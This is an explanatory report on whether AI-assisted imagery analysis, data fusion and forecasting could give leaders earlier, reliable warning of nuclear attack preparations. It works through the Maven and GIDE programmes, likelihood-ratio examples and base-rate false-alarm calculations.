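How unusual it is to see eight heavy vehicles depends on the base. Suppose analysts have 200 usable earlier images of this depot, showing an average of three heavy vehicles with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of two. Eight is two and a half standard deviations above that average. If the counts followed a bell curve, ordinary activity would produce a count that high about once in 160 images. In practice it would probably do so more often, because a depot can be quiet for weeks and then crowded during an exercise.

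The baseline is incomplete because many imaging satellites cross a given place at about the same local time each day. Their pictures might cover mid-morning well and include almost nothing from 2 a.m., so night-time convoys could be routine even if nobody had ever photographed one. Baselines also go out of date. A system trained before Russian garrisons began parking vehicles under camouflage nets would have kept raising alerts until somebody updated it.

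A system can flag unusual scenes for analysts in several ways, which differ mainly in what people must supply in advance.

| Method | What people supply | What it would do with the convoy | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | A place and a threshold, such as eight heavy vehicles near a bunker | Raise an alert when the count reaches eight | Ignores a convoy of seven; raises an alert at every large exercise |
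| Supervised detector | Many labelled pictures of the objects | Mark and label each vehicle | Misses vehicles unlike those in its training pictures |
| Unsupervised anomaly detection | A long record of the site, without labels | Flag the night as unlike earlier nights | Flags snow or roadworks too, and gives no reason |
| Language model | Written reports and instructions | Gather and summarise reports about the depot | Drops a caveat, or turns two reports of one event into two events |

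One common form of unsupervised detection uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images of a site and rebuild them. After training on ordinary nights, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly, so a large error in the rebuilt image can set off an alert. Analysts don't have to guess beforehand what an attacker's preparations would look like, but the system reacts to anything unfamiliar, most of it harmless.

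A hand-written rule is easier to check because an analyst can read it and see why the alert went off. In practice, the methods work best together. A detector supplies the count, a rule or statistical test compares it with the baseline, and a language model collects background information.

US Northern Command, which defends North America, tried alerts of this kind in its Global Information Dominance Experiments, which began in December 2020. Its commander at the time, General Glen VanHerck, said operators could "set parameters where it will trip an alert" and then point another sensor at the place, according to TWZ's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence*. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who planned the first three experiments, gave Air Force Magazine an example very similar to the depot one. A machine would alert people that the number of vehicles at an adversary's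 bomber base had changed in the past 24 hours, and a person would then compare this with other intelligence.

The first three experiments ran mainly on historical data. Neither officer said how many alerts were worthless, so their accounts show that the method can work but not how well it works.

### A second look, and other kinds of evidence

An alert about the convoy is most useful while the convoy is still there, so intelligence agencies use a method called tipping and cueing, in which a detection by one sensor directs another to the same spot. Software can also speed up requests for satellite imagery. Whitworth (2025), then NGA's director, reported in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that a simpler interface had cut the time needed to write a request from 60 minutes to five in exercises. But with six hours between satellite passes, saving 55 minutes helps only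 if it gets the request in before a pass it would otherwise have missed.

Satellites are also in demand, so an automatic system would have to rank its requests. If it asked for a closer look at every unusual car park, it would soon use up the available passes. A second image of the depot could show that the eight vehicles are real, rather than shadows or containers that the detector had misread, but it couldn't show what they were carrying.

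Analysts need different kinds of evidence to detect nuclear preparations. For example, receivers might have recorded a burst of radio traffic near a depot, and railway records might list flat wagons bound for the nearest station. Such records are hard to match because the source of a radio signal may be uncertain by several kilometres, a railway record may give only a date, and the same unit may appear under different names in different reports. Programs that link records typically score each possible match by how close the records are in time, place and description. A wrong match can make two unrelated events look like a single important one.

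Language models are well suited to the written part of this work. They can translate reports, extract the place and time from each, and group those that seem to describe the same event. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* that the cybersecurity chief of the US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, has said AI tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks. Whitworth said that NGA's maritime safety office, which uses software to help categorise 1,100 messages a day, was making 35 per cent fewer data-entry errors. A mistake in a message about a harbour can be corrected fairly easily, but a summary of a report about a warhead depot could make a rumour look like a confirmed fact if it left out the words "according to a single source".

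### Maven

Maven is the American programme that comes closest to joining these steps. It began in 2017, when intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies, according to *Written Statement for the Record* by Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The engineers wanted software to go through the video and alert analysts when something of interest appeared.

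The name Maven now covers two related systems. NGA Maven detects objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System is a wider platform where users see such detections alongside other data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that in 2022 the Biden administration gave the imagery work to NGA and the text-based functions to Stanley's office. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence ordered all oversight of the Smart System to move to Stanley's office.

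NGA Maven grew from 20,000 active users in May 2025, by Whitworth's count, to more than 30,000 by March 2026, according to the agency's deputy director in *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* (Markham, 2026). It produces millions of detections. Military commands told NGA that Maven had cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 per cent in some cases. Markham adds that automated tools for detecting change, extracting features and recognising patterns do about 30 per cent of basic analytic work.

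The Smart System had more than 50,000 users by May 2026, and Stanley says his teams have connected new sources of signals intelligence to it. An official quoted by Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

These figures measure adoption and speed. They don't include the share of detections that were correct or the share of real objects that the software missed. Marcum and colleagues published both for their much smaller search. The 80 per cent figure is a best case, and the officials don't give an average. NGA has a process for checking the quality of its models, and by May 2025 it had accredited two.

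It is also uncertain how much of this experience would carry over to a warhead depot. Most published examples involve finding targets in wartime. The logistics databases that Stanley mentions track American cargo and medical evacuations. The useful records for the convoy would be Russian, and Russia has strong reasons to withhold them.

### Combining the signs into a probability

Fusion turns the separate signs into one assessment. A simple method gives each sign a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the sign if an attack is in preparation divided by the chance of seeing it if no attack is in preparation. The software then multiplies:

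odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio of each sign

Suppose that in a tense week a government puts the chance that Russia is preparing a nuclear attack at one in a thousand, or odds of 1 to 999. Satellites would detect a convoy like this one in 40 per cent of weeks when Russia was preparing an attack and in 2 per cent of other weeks, so the convoy's likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 2, or 20. Heavy radio traffic near the depot would occur in 60 per cent of such weeks and 6 per cent of others, which gives a ratio of 10.

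If the two signs were independent, their combined ratio would be 20 × 10, or 200. The odds would rise to 200 to 999, a probability of about 17 per cent. But an exercise produces both convoys and radio traffic. Suppose radio traffic is heavy in 40 per cent of ordinary weeks with a convoy, and in 60 per cent of weeks of preparation, whether or not satellites catch the convoy. Once an analyst knows about the convoy, the ratio for heavy radio traffic is only 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. The combined ratio is then 20 × 1.5, or 30, and the probability is about 3 per cent.

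| How the software counts the evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of attack preparations |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy only | 20 | 2.0% |
| Convoy and radio traffic, allowing for exercises | 30 | 2.9% |
| Convoy and radio traffic, treated as independent | 200 | 16.7% |
| The same, with a second image of the convoy counted as a new sign | 4,000 | 80.0% |

The last row shows an easy mistake, in which the software multiplies by 20 twice because two satellites photographed the same eight vehicles. The second photograph makes a detection error less likely, but it adds hardly any evidence about the convoy's purpose. The situation on the ground is the same in the second row and the last, but a leader might ignore a 3 per cent warning and act on an 80 per cent one.

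Designers can reduce this error with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The network would include an exercise as a possible cause of both the convoy and the radio traffic, so it would not count the two as separate proof of an attack. But it can only account for shared causes that someone thought to include.

A week without a sighting is only weak evidence that an adversary is not preparing. With the same numbers, satellites detect no convoy in 60 per cent of weeks of preparation and 98 per cent of other weeks, so the absence of a sighting is about 0.6 times as likely during preparation as at other times. It would lower the probability of preparation only from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.6 in 1,000.

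AI can rapidly combine inputs from different sensors, as Saltini and colleagues point out, but this multiplication is simple enough to do without it. Finding the right numbers is harder. Years of watching the depot can show how often convoys appear in ordinary weeks. Nuclear attacks are too rare to provide a comparable record of the weeks before them, so experts have to estimate the numerator of every ratio. If they estimated the convoy's figure at 10 per cent instead of 40 per cent, its ratio would fall from 20 to 5.

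### From the movement to the reason for it

The finished report should give the analyst the probability along with the images, baseline and radio record it is based on. A report finished at 2 a.m. would probably go to a night shift. In remarks NGA published in 2024, its director described an operations centre that evaluates new imagery overnight and has the authority to decide what to send out.

NGA already sends out some products without human handling. Whitworth said in a talk that the agency labels them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Station HYPO, a website about naval cryptology. The label is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how often such products are wrong.

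In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency describes the warning mission as a search for something "anomalous, different from the baseline". An unusual convoy fits that description whether it is collecting warheads for an attack, taking them away for maintenance or rehearsing with dummy warheads. Better detectors will find more convoys and count them more accurately, but they may not show which of these a convoy is doing.

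In May 2024 China held large exercises around Taiwan. Taiwan reported the ships and aircraft in detail, but governments still couldn't be sure whether they were watching political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes this case and argues that AI can flag unusual activity in seconds, while judging intentions takes people much longer.

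Software may be able to contribute more than that. A language model could list the possible reasons for the convoy and search for evidence that distinguishes them. It could check whether Russia had announced an exercise, whether a similar convoy came in the same week last year and whether other depots were busy on the same night. A model might do in a few minutes what would take a person a day. If the same vehicles came back the next morning and unloaded at the same bunker, an exercise would become more likely. But that evidence would arrive hours after the convoy set out, and the most direct evidence of its purpose would be its commander's orders, which satellites cannot photograph.

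## How many hours or days could machine analysis add?

Machine analysis could give leaders most of an extra day to decide if an adversary takes several days to prepare an attack, but no extra time if preparation takes only a few hours. One American general has claimed a gain of "days". Whether the general's estimate or the lower one is more accurate depends on how slowly the warning would have reached leaders without machine analysis.

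Before a sign of preparation becomes a warning, a satellite or some other source has to record it. Analysts have to find it in the data and work out what it is. Other agencies look for corroboration, and then somebody has to brief the leaders. Each step uses up part of the lead time:

decision time = lead time − (collection + analysis + corroboration + briefing)

Software that finds vehicles in an image and compares them with a baseline mainly shortens the analysis. It can also speed up a request for another image or a search for related reports, but it can't make a satellite pass overhead sooner or an informant report sooner.

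### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an adversary begins moving warheads 72 hours before it attacks. Six hours pass before a satellite photographs the movement. The image waits in a queue before analysts study it, which takes another 20 hours. Agencies spend 10 hours looking for corroboration and 4 more writing the warning and getting it to the president. These delays total 40 hours, leaving the president 32 hours before the attack.

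Now suppose software examines the image and an analyst confirms the result, all within half an hour. The delays fall to 20.5 hours and the president has 51.5 hours to decide. The analysis is 40 times faster, but decision time grows by only about 60 per cent, because the other steps still take 20 hours.

| Time from first sign to attack | Decision time with 20 hours of analysis | Decision time with half an hour of analysis | Gain |
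|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 32 hours | 51.5 hours | 19.5 hours |
| 48 hours | 8 hours | 27.5 hours | 19.5 hours |
| 24 hours | None | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 12 hours | None | None | None |

The gain never exceeds 19.5 hours, the time the software saves in analysis. The gain in the third row is smaller but may matter more, because a president who would have had no warning now has three and a half hours. In the last row, the attack comes eight and a half hours before the warning is ready. A Russian unit that received its warheads directly from a national depot might fit that row. The table may not apply to missiles that already carry their warheads, since their crews don't need to make any visible preparations.

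A government could still get some warning of an attack that takes 12 hours to prepare if it shortened the other delays as well as the analysis. If a satellite photographed the movement within an hour, machine analysis took half an hour, corroboration took three hours and the briefing took one, the president would have six and a half hours left. But corroboration is the step most likely to catch a mistake, so hurrying it makes a false alarm more likely to reach the president.

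Leaders may also refuse to act on a single sign. Suppose the president waits for a second one, such as an informant's report that missile crews have received their orders, and that report arrives six hours before the attack. The president then has six hours to act whether analysts took 20 hours or half an hour to examine the first image, so the faster analysis adds no time. The president would have good reason to wait, because in the earlier example of a Russian depot, a convoy on its own raised the probability of attack preparations to only 2 per cent. Faster software would help again if the second sign were already in the government's own unread data.

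The 20 hours is the most uncertain number in the example. Software can save less than an hour if analysts already look at every new image of a depot within an hour, but nearly three days if images wait that long. Governments don't publish these waiting times, so official claims about how much time AI has saved are hard to judge.

### The claim of "days"

General Glen VanHerck, then commander of both US Northern Command and NORAD, made the strongest of these claims on 28 July 2021. He had just finished the third Global Information Dominance Experiment (GIDE 3) and told reporters that AI was letting commanders see an adversary's moves much sooner. "I'm talking not minutes and hours, I'm talking days," he said, according to the Pentagon transcript reprinted in Military Online's *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021).

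GIDE 3 ran from 8 to 15 July and involved all 11 U.S. combatant commands. Much of it concerned contested logistics, the problem of moving forces and supplies while an enemy interferes. VanHerck's example was losing the Panama Canal as a route. *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*, a release from NORAD and U.S. Northern Command, divides the event into three stages. The first dealt with earlier indications and warnings. In the second, the commands planned their response to the logistics problem. In the third, they tried Matchmaker, software that helped them find options for deterring or fighting the adversary. The release doesn't mention nuclear preparations in any stage.

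VanHerck attributed the extra days to faster and fuller analysis of data from existing sensors, and doubted that the experiment contained any new technology. He said intelligence agencies had sometimes let an analyst study material for days before sharing it, and nobody had looked at some satellite images. Software could now go through them within minutes. He described the same problem with the radars that guard the northern approaches to North America. About 98 per cent of their data had gone unanalysed until the command applied a machine-learning program called Pathfinder, which could assess all of it.

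A gain of days is therefore arithmetically possible. If the image in the worked example had sat unread for 72 hours, the analysts' warning would have come after the attack, while the software would still have given the president 51.5 hours. Such a delay is quite believable for a port or car park that nobody was watching closely, but less so for a Russian warhead depot or submarine base. American analysts have watched those sites for decades and presumably look at new images of them first, so a gain of hours seems more likely there.

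To check the claim, an outsider would need to know when the software raised an alert for each event and when analysts would have reported the same thing without it, as well as which events the software missed and which alerts were false alarms. The Pentagon has not published this information. VanHerck avoided specifics because much of the experiment was classified, according to the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021).

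VanHerck gave one specific figure in an interview with Breaking Defense. He asked the reporter to imagine that satellites, signals intelligence and social media had given three more days' notice of the Russian build-up near Ukraine in March 2021. Diplomats and allies could have used those days to negotiate or to position forces. But he introduced the example with "let's just say", so the three days were a hypothetical, not a result. The example is also weak evidence for better warning of attacks, because Russia did not invade that spring.

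Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* adds that VanHerck presented the event more as a test of whether people in different commands could use the tools together than as a trial of new tools. He had seen the results on that narrower question himself. He was also confident that the tools were ready to field "tomorrow," and he may have had good classified evidence for this, but the public has only his statement.

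### What the later experiments measured

In 2022 the Pentagon gave the experiments to its new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments* (Dietlin, 2023) announced their relaunch, and the experiments have since run about every three months.

The fullest public review is *Defense Command and Control* (2025), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Twelve experiments had taken place by then, with objectives in three areas: sharing data among the commands, finding and attacking targets, and working with allies. After one event, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, reported a tenfold increase in the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. Another event linked two large data systems so that planners could see immediately whether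 a proposed operation would run short of supplies, instead of comparing documents and slides from separate teams as they had before.

Both are real improvements, but the auditors don't report that either helped commanders learn of an adversary's preparations earlier. They also found that the organisers had not shared their lessons widely, and that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress in the wider effort to connect its command systems. Without one, the Pentagon would struggle to show whether it had added days of warning.

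The thirteenth experiment, in April 2025, moved further from VanHerck's subject. DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025) describes a network for passing data between units with poor connections, along with generative AI tools from several outside suppliers. According to an internal document, the tools shortened "decision-loops", and an official declined to say who made them or what they did. CDAO, the digital office, still lists detecting threats among the experiments' aims in *CJADC2*, its description of the work. But the results officials publicise are mostly about acting faster once a conflict has begun.

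### More time, or faster decisions?

At VanHerck's briefing, a reporter asked whether AI might create a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which commanders who already feared an adversary's intentions read the new information as confirmation. VanHerck answered that the effect would be "exactly the opposite". When information arrives late, leaders can only react and may feel forced to escalate. If they learn sooner what the other side is doing, they can pick up the phone or move forces to deter it.

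Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. AI can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more data, so early warning systems that used it could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. Her main example is the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, which concerned missiles supposedly in flight. In such cases, the flight time limits how much time any software can add. Her argument is stronger for intelligence and surveillance, which she also mentions, because preparations for an attack can last for days. She also notes that little data exists from real nuclear crises, and she expects that a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

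US Strategic Command aims instead to speed up decisions. In March 2025 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping the authority. Faster decisions are easy to confuse with more time to decide. If AI lets a staff prepare the president's options in one hour instead of five, the president has four more hours to think, unless everyone then expects an answer four hours earlier.

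Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes Cotton's testimony but is more worried than Cotton. Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, so he is not hostile to military AI. He accepts that leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises. But he worries that AI in ordinary intelligence systems could shape what leaders believe without their knowing it, and that in a real crisis they might have no time to ask how it did so. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

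That would be sensible, but somebody would then have to check the AI's contribution, which takes time. In the worked example, the gain would disappear if agencies distrusted the software enough to spend 29.5 hours on corroboration instead of ten. Software that shows its evidence, such as the image and the earlier ones it was compared with, should need less checking than software that gives only a score.

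Dennis Phua raised another doubt in the RSIS commentary of June 2026, arguing that faster warning may leave leaders less time to weigh explanations, consult allies and consider how their own actions will look. This is because leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion. If doing nothing seems riskier than a limited step, they may take the step as soon as the alert arrives.

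In the worked example, the software's result is ready six and a half hours after the warheads begin to move, but corroboration takes another ten hours. A president who raised the readiness of bombers on the raw alert alone would be acting on less information than the slower system would have supplied. The adversary might then respond to the bombers, and analysts would have to work out which of its movements were part of the original preparations and which were responses to the bombers.

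Phua doesn't test this argument. His two historical cases, from 1983 and 1995, involved sensor reports of launches, and he says they don't show that AI would produce similar crises. Still, he identifies a real weakness in the hopeful case. VanHerck and Messmer both assume that leaders will use the extra hours for diplomacy, but the software doesn't ensure that they will.

### Forecasting before the first sign

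The gains discussed so far all depend on a visible sign of preparation. A system that could forecast an attack before the adversary began to prepare would also add time, and it would help most where preparations are short. A reliable forecast one week ahead would be worth far more than 19.5 hours.

In April 2025, no AI system could "reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints", according to *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report by Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. The report, based on a review of three years of research and interviews with officials, academics and companies, gave two main reasons for this. Such events are rare and the records of them are patchy, so a model has little to learn from. Many also depend on the decisions of one person, whose intentions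 may be impulsive or deliberately hidden. Both reasons apply especially strongly to a nuclear attack.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also found that more specific forecasts reach less far ahead. Some companies claim to score a country's risk of instability two years in advance. Forecasts of the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, work over weeks or months. Predictions of where something will happen often reach no more than a week, and companies offer them mainly for closely watched places such as Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait. A nuclear warning would have to be at least that specific. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that policymakers don't need a model to know that Niger is less stable than Denmark, and the long-range scores would likewise mostly repeat political warning that leaders already had.

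They expected rapid improvement, and AI has advanced a great deal since. They mention reports that the company Rhombus Power used AI to predict Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. One such success is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how often the system predicted attacks that never happened.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether two language models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, could predict if deaths from armed conflict would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level during a 30-day period. The test covered 660 cases in 22 countries, and at first the models received only the country's name and the dates. Both did worse than a simple statistical formula that used eleven facts about recent violence but not the country's identity. The formula scored 0.40 on F1, where 1 is perfect. Llama 3.3 scored 0.37, and GPT-4o scored 0.33, the same as a rule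 that predicted escalation every time.

Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into violent and peaceful ones rather than forecasting. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries that receive little English-language news coverage for the amount of violence in them, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five real escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The formula caught all five but also raised 17 false alarms. A nuclear warning system with the same flaw as the models might treat every movement in one country as threatening and every movement in another as routine.

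Nemkova then gave the models three months of figures on recent conflict events, and their overall scores fell to 0.25 for Llama and 0.17 for GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what a government could build today. The comparison with a simple formula is still useful, because a new system should beat such a formula before anyone relies on it.

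*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (August 2026) gives language models 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators and the predictions of two conventional machine-learning models for each case, and tests their forecasts for the next 14 days. Its main test has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Deaths rose past the threshold for escalation in 21 per cent of them, so a forecaster had dozens of escalations to learn from and be judged on. No comparable collection of preparations for nuclear attack exists. These tests also mainly concern whether existing violence will get worse, which is easier to judge from recent trends than whether a leader will use a nuclear weapon for the first time.

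Tests on past crises are also difficult because a model may remember how they ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend not to know doesn't reliably work. The researchers instead examined how models reasoned about a crisis as it unfolded, using only the information available at the time. They also cite an earlier study, *EvolveCast*, in which models changed their forecasts too little when new evidence arrived. In a warning system, that fault would leave leaders less time to decide, because the software might read an alarming image within minutes but need several more images before it raised its estimate enough to alert anyone.

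### The warning before the invasion of Ukraine

Leaders can also waste early warning by not believing it, as many did before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. American and British intelligence agencies foresaw the attack months ahead. In October 2021 the CIA and MI6 sent Kyiv official memos setting out their new assessments, according to NDTV. That was at least 116 days before the invasion, far more time than any plausible improvement in image analysis could add. President Biden also sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to warn Putin, according to Censor.NET's *How CIA and MI6 warned of Russian invasion*.

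Most European governments still doubted that Russia would invade, and so did Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The fullest account is a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, reprinted as Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026). It describes a spectacular success for the CIA and MI6 and a profound failure for the European intelligence services that refused to believe them. But the CIA and MI6 also made the serious mistake of assuming that Russia would win quickly.

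Better imagery would probably not have settled the argument, because the governments disagreed about what the Russian troops were for. Satellite images and open sources made the build-up "undeniable", according to *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, which the British defence think tank RUSI published around the time of the invasion. Russia had massed forces in the same region the previous spring without invading, and that may have made a second build-up look like another bluff. The United States also published so many warnings that critics mocked it for crying wolf. Intelligence about Russian orders, which is very different from a count of vehicles, arrived late. American officials said only in the final days that they had intelligence that Russian commanders had received orders to proceed, and Biden then declared himself "convinced".

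Governments that saw the same troops behaved differently. Nasha Niva reports that in mid-February the American and British embassies left Kyiv after destroying secret equipment, and that key staff at the Ministry of Defence in London moved into nearby hotels so that they could reach their desks within minutes. President Macron of France and Chancellor Scholz of Germany still thought they could talk Putin out of invading, and both travelled to Moscow that month. Britain made better use of the time. In *When Russia attacked, it felt like a political tsunami* (Freedman and Freedman, 2026), its former military chief, Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, credited "extraordinary intelligence" for the country's early commitment to Ukraine.

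A nuclear warning would probably leave much less time for persuasion. Cynthia Grabo's rule is that a warning doesn't exist until the policymaker knows it is one, so the calculation must also include the time needed to convince the policymaker. Software has no obvious way to shorten that delay, but faster analysis could leave more time for it. If the president in the worked example took two days to believe the warning, the faster system would have left three and a half hours to act on it, and the slower one would have left none.

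## How often would the warning be false, and can it be deceived?

On an ordinary day, almost every alarm from an automated warning system would be false, because preparations for a nuclear attack are so rare. An alarm during a crisis would be much more credible, as long as the system didn't also react to an adversary's defensive precautions. Nobody knows how well it would distinguish those precautions from preparations for an attack, and an adversary preparing to attack would do its best to fool it.

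### No examples to learn from

No state has ever launched a nuclear first strike against another nuclear-armed state. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that this leaves "zero actual data" on which signs would reliably precede such an attack, so a program that learns from examples would have none to learn from. Analysts could write rules by hand instead, but they don't know the right signs either. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that a machine-learning system could at best report that some behaviour was outside the norm.

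They still think such reports would be useful, because software can search far more data for unusual activity than people can. They doubt the next step, in which a system combines the reports into a likelihood of attack, because the adversary's leaders might not yet have decided whether to attack.

The wording of an alert also matters. In the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, the duty officer's screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellites had measured only a flash of light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that an officer would be less likely to trust the machine too much if the alert read "flash". Similarly, an alert about a warhead depot would report eight heavy vehicles beside a bunker, not "attack preparations". Someone would then have to work out what the vehicles were doing, which takes time.

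Designers could try to fill the gap with simulated data. This works reasonably well for objects, as in the University of Missouri search for missile sites, which trained its detector largely on altered copies of real pictures. But it can cause errors with mobile missile launchers, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Because there are many pictures of lorries and few of launchers, a detector can score well in training by labelling doubtful vehicles as lorries, and it will then miss launchers. Adding synthetic pictures of launchers helps it find more of them, but also makes it mistake some real lorries for launchers.

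Simulating a whole attack is harder, because nobody has a real one to compare it with. If the scenario writers assume that Russia would disperse its mobile launchers before striking, the software will learn to look for dispersal. If Russia then left the launchers in their garages, the software would miss the attack. Good results on simulated attacks would show only that the system could recognise the attacks its designers had imagined.

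There have been many real conventional mobilisations. The Russian build-ups near Ukraine in 2021 and 2022 even provide similar images with different outcomes. A system could learn from such cases how railways, fuel depots and field hospitals look before an invasion, but it would learn very little about warheads. Its designers also couldn't check whether the lessons carried over to a nuclear attack. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* could at least make that kind of check for ordinary conflict, by running its forecasting system unchanged on 300 set-aside cases from 12 countries that had played no part in building it.

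Nuclear exercises more closely resemble preparations for an attack, because crews practise many of the steps they would take in a war. But every exercise so far has ended without an attack, so a system trained only on exercises might always classify these steps as harmless.

General-purpose models are the best answer to the missing-data argument, which Horowitz and colleagues made in 2019, when such models were far weaker. A current language model doesn't need labelled examples of nuclear attacks. It can read an adversary's doctrine, work out what its forces would have to do and explain why a convoy looks more like a delivery than routine maintenance. Human analysts, who haven't seen a nuclear attack either, reason in much the same way. Software can therefore now do more than flag unusual behaviour.

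The lack of data still makes a model's estimates hard to check. If a model puts the chance of attack at 30 per cent, researchers would need many cases in which it gave that figure to see whether about three in ten ended in an attack. They have no such cases for the model or for human analysts, so any figure for how often either would detect real preparations for an attack is a guess.

### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

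The figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose an adversary prepares a nuclear attack once in 50 years and the preparations are visible for one day. A system checks every day. It has a 95 per cent chance of detecting the preparations and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other days.

Fifty years contain about 18,262 days. The system would raise roughly 183 false alarms in that time, or one every 100 days, against at most one correct alarm:

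chance that an alarm is right = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 182.6) = about 0.5 per cent

If the preparations stayed visible for four days, the figure would still be only about 2 per cent. A system can detect 95 per cent of attacks and still be right in far fewer than 95 per cent of its alarms, because attacks are so rare. Ignoring that rarity is called the base-rate fallacy.

Computer security has the same problem, since intrusions are rare among the vast number of harmless events on a network. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 warning about this. Erbacher found that most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms on about one in 100 harmless events, with a rare exception reaching one in 1,000. Those detectors have real intrusions to learn from, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is not an especially harsh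 assumption for a nuclear warning system. Even at one in 1,000, only about 5 per cent of the nuclear system's peacetime alarms would be correct.

Nemkova's forecasting test gives a real example of this effect. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in every case from some countries, and was right in 10 of 30 cases from Burkina Faso and 3 of 30 from Myanmar. Its warnings were less reliable in Myanmar because escalation was less common there.

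An alarm is more likely to be right in a crisis because the chance of attack is already higher. In 2,000 hypothetical crises, each with a one-in-20 chance that the adversary is preparing to attack, there would be 100 real preparations, of which the system would detect 95. In the other 1,900 crises, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 19 false alarms. So 95 of the 114 alarms, or about 83 per cent, would be right.

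But an adversary that fears being attacked may disperse its forces purely to protect them. Suppose these precautions set off the system in 40 per cent of the crises in which no attack is coming. It would then raise 760 false alarms along with the 95 correct ones, so only about 11 per cent of its alarms would be right.

| Situation | Chance of attack preparations before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance that the alarm is right |
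|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 18,262 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary day, with a better detector | 1 in 18,262 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Crisis | 1 in 20 | 1% | 83% |
| Crisis with defensive alerts | 1 in 20 | 40% | 11% |
| Milder crisis with defensive alerts | 1 in 100 | 40% | 2% |

The detection rate is 95 per cent in every row. In the fourth row, the alarm raises the estimated chance of attack only from 5 to 11 per cent, so a leader would learn little beyond what the crisis had already shown.

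Human analysts would check these alarms before they reached a leader, which could help a great deal in peacetime. Suppose the analysts dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and passed on 95 per cent of the real ones. Leaders would then receive about two false warnings in 50 years, and each warning they received would have about a one-in-three chance of being right. In a crisis, analysts would find the false alarms harder to dismiss, because the launchers really would have moved.

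The absence of an alarm could also be informative. With the figures in the fourth row, it would lower the chance of attack from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. This reassurance depends on the 95 per cent detection rate, which nobody can measure. If the adversary's concealment had cut detection to 50 per cent, the absence of an alarm would lower the chance only to about 4 per cent.

### Why peacetime results say little about a crisis

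A government could measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary days quite easily by running the system for ten years and counting the alarms. But if only 30 of those roughly 3,650 days fell in serious crises, the average would be almost useless for estimating the false-alarm rate in a crisis. The system could raise 12 false alarms during the 30 crisis days and 25 during all the rest, which would give it an overall rate of about 1 per cent but a crisis rate of 40 per cent.

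A very low false-alarm rate is hard to prove, even for peacetime. For half of its alarms on ordinary days to be right, the system could raise only one false alarm about every 53 years. To be 95 per cent confident that it met that standard, its operators would have to run it for roughly 158 years without a false alarm. They could save time by replaying archived images, but older images come from different satellites and show different forces.

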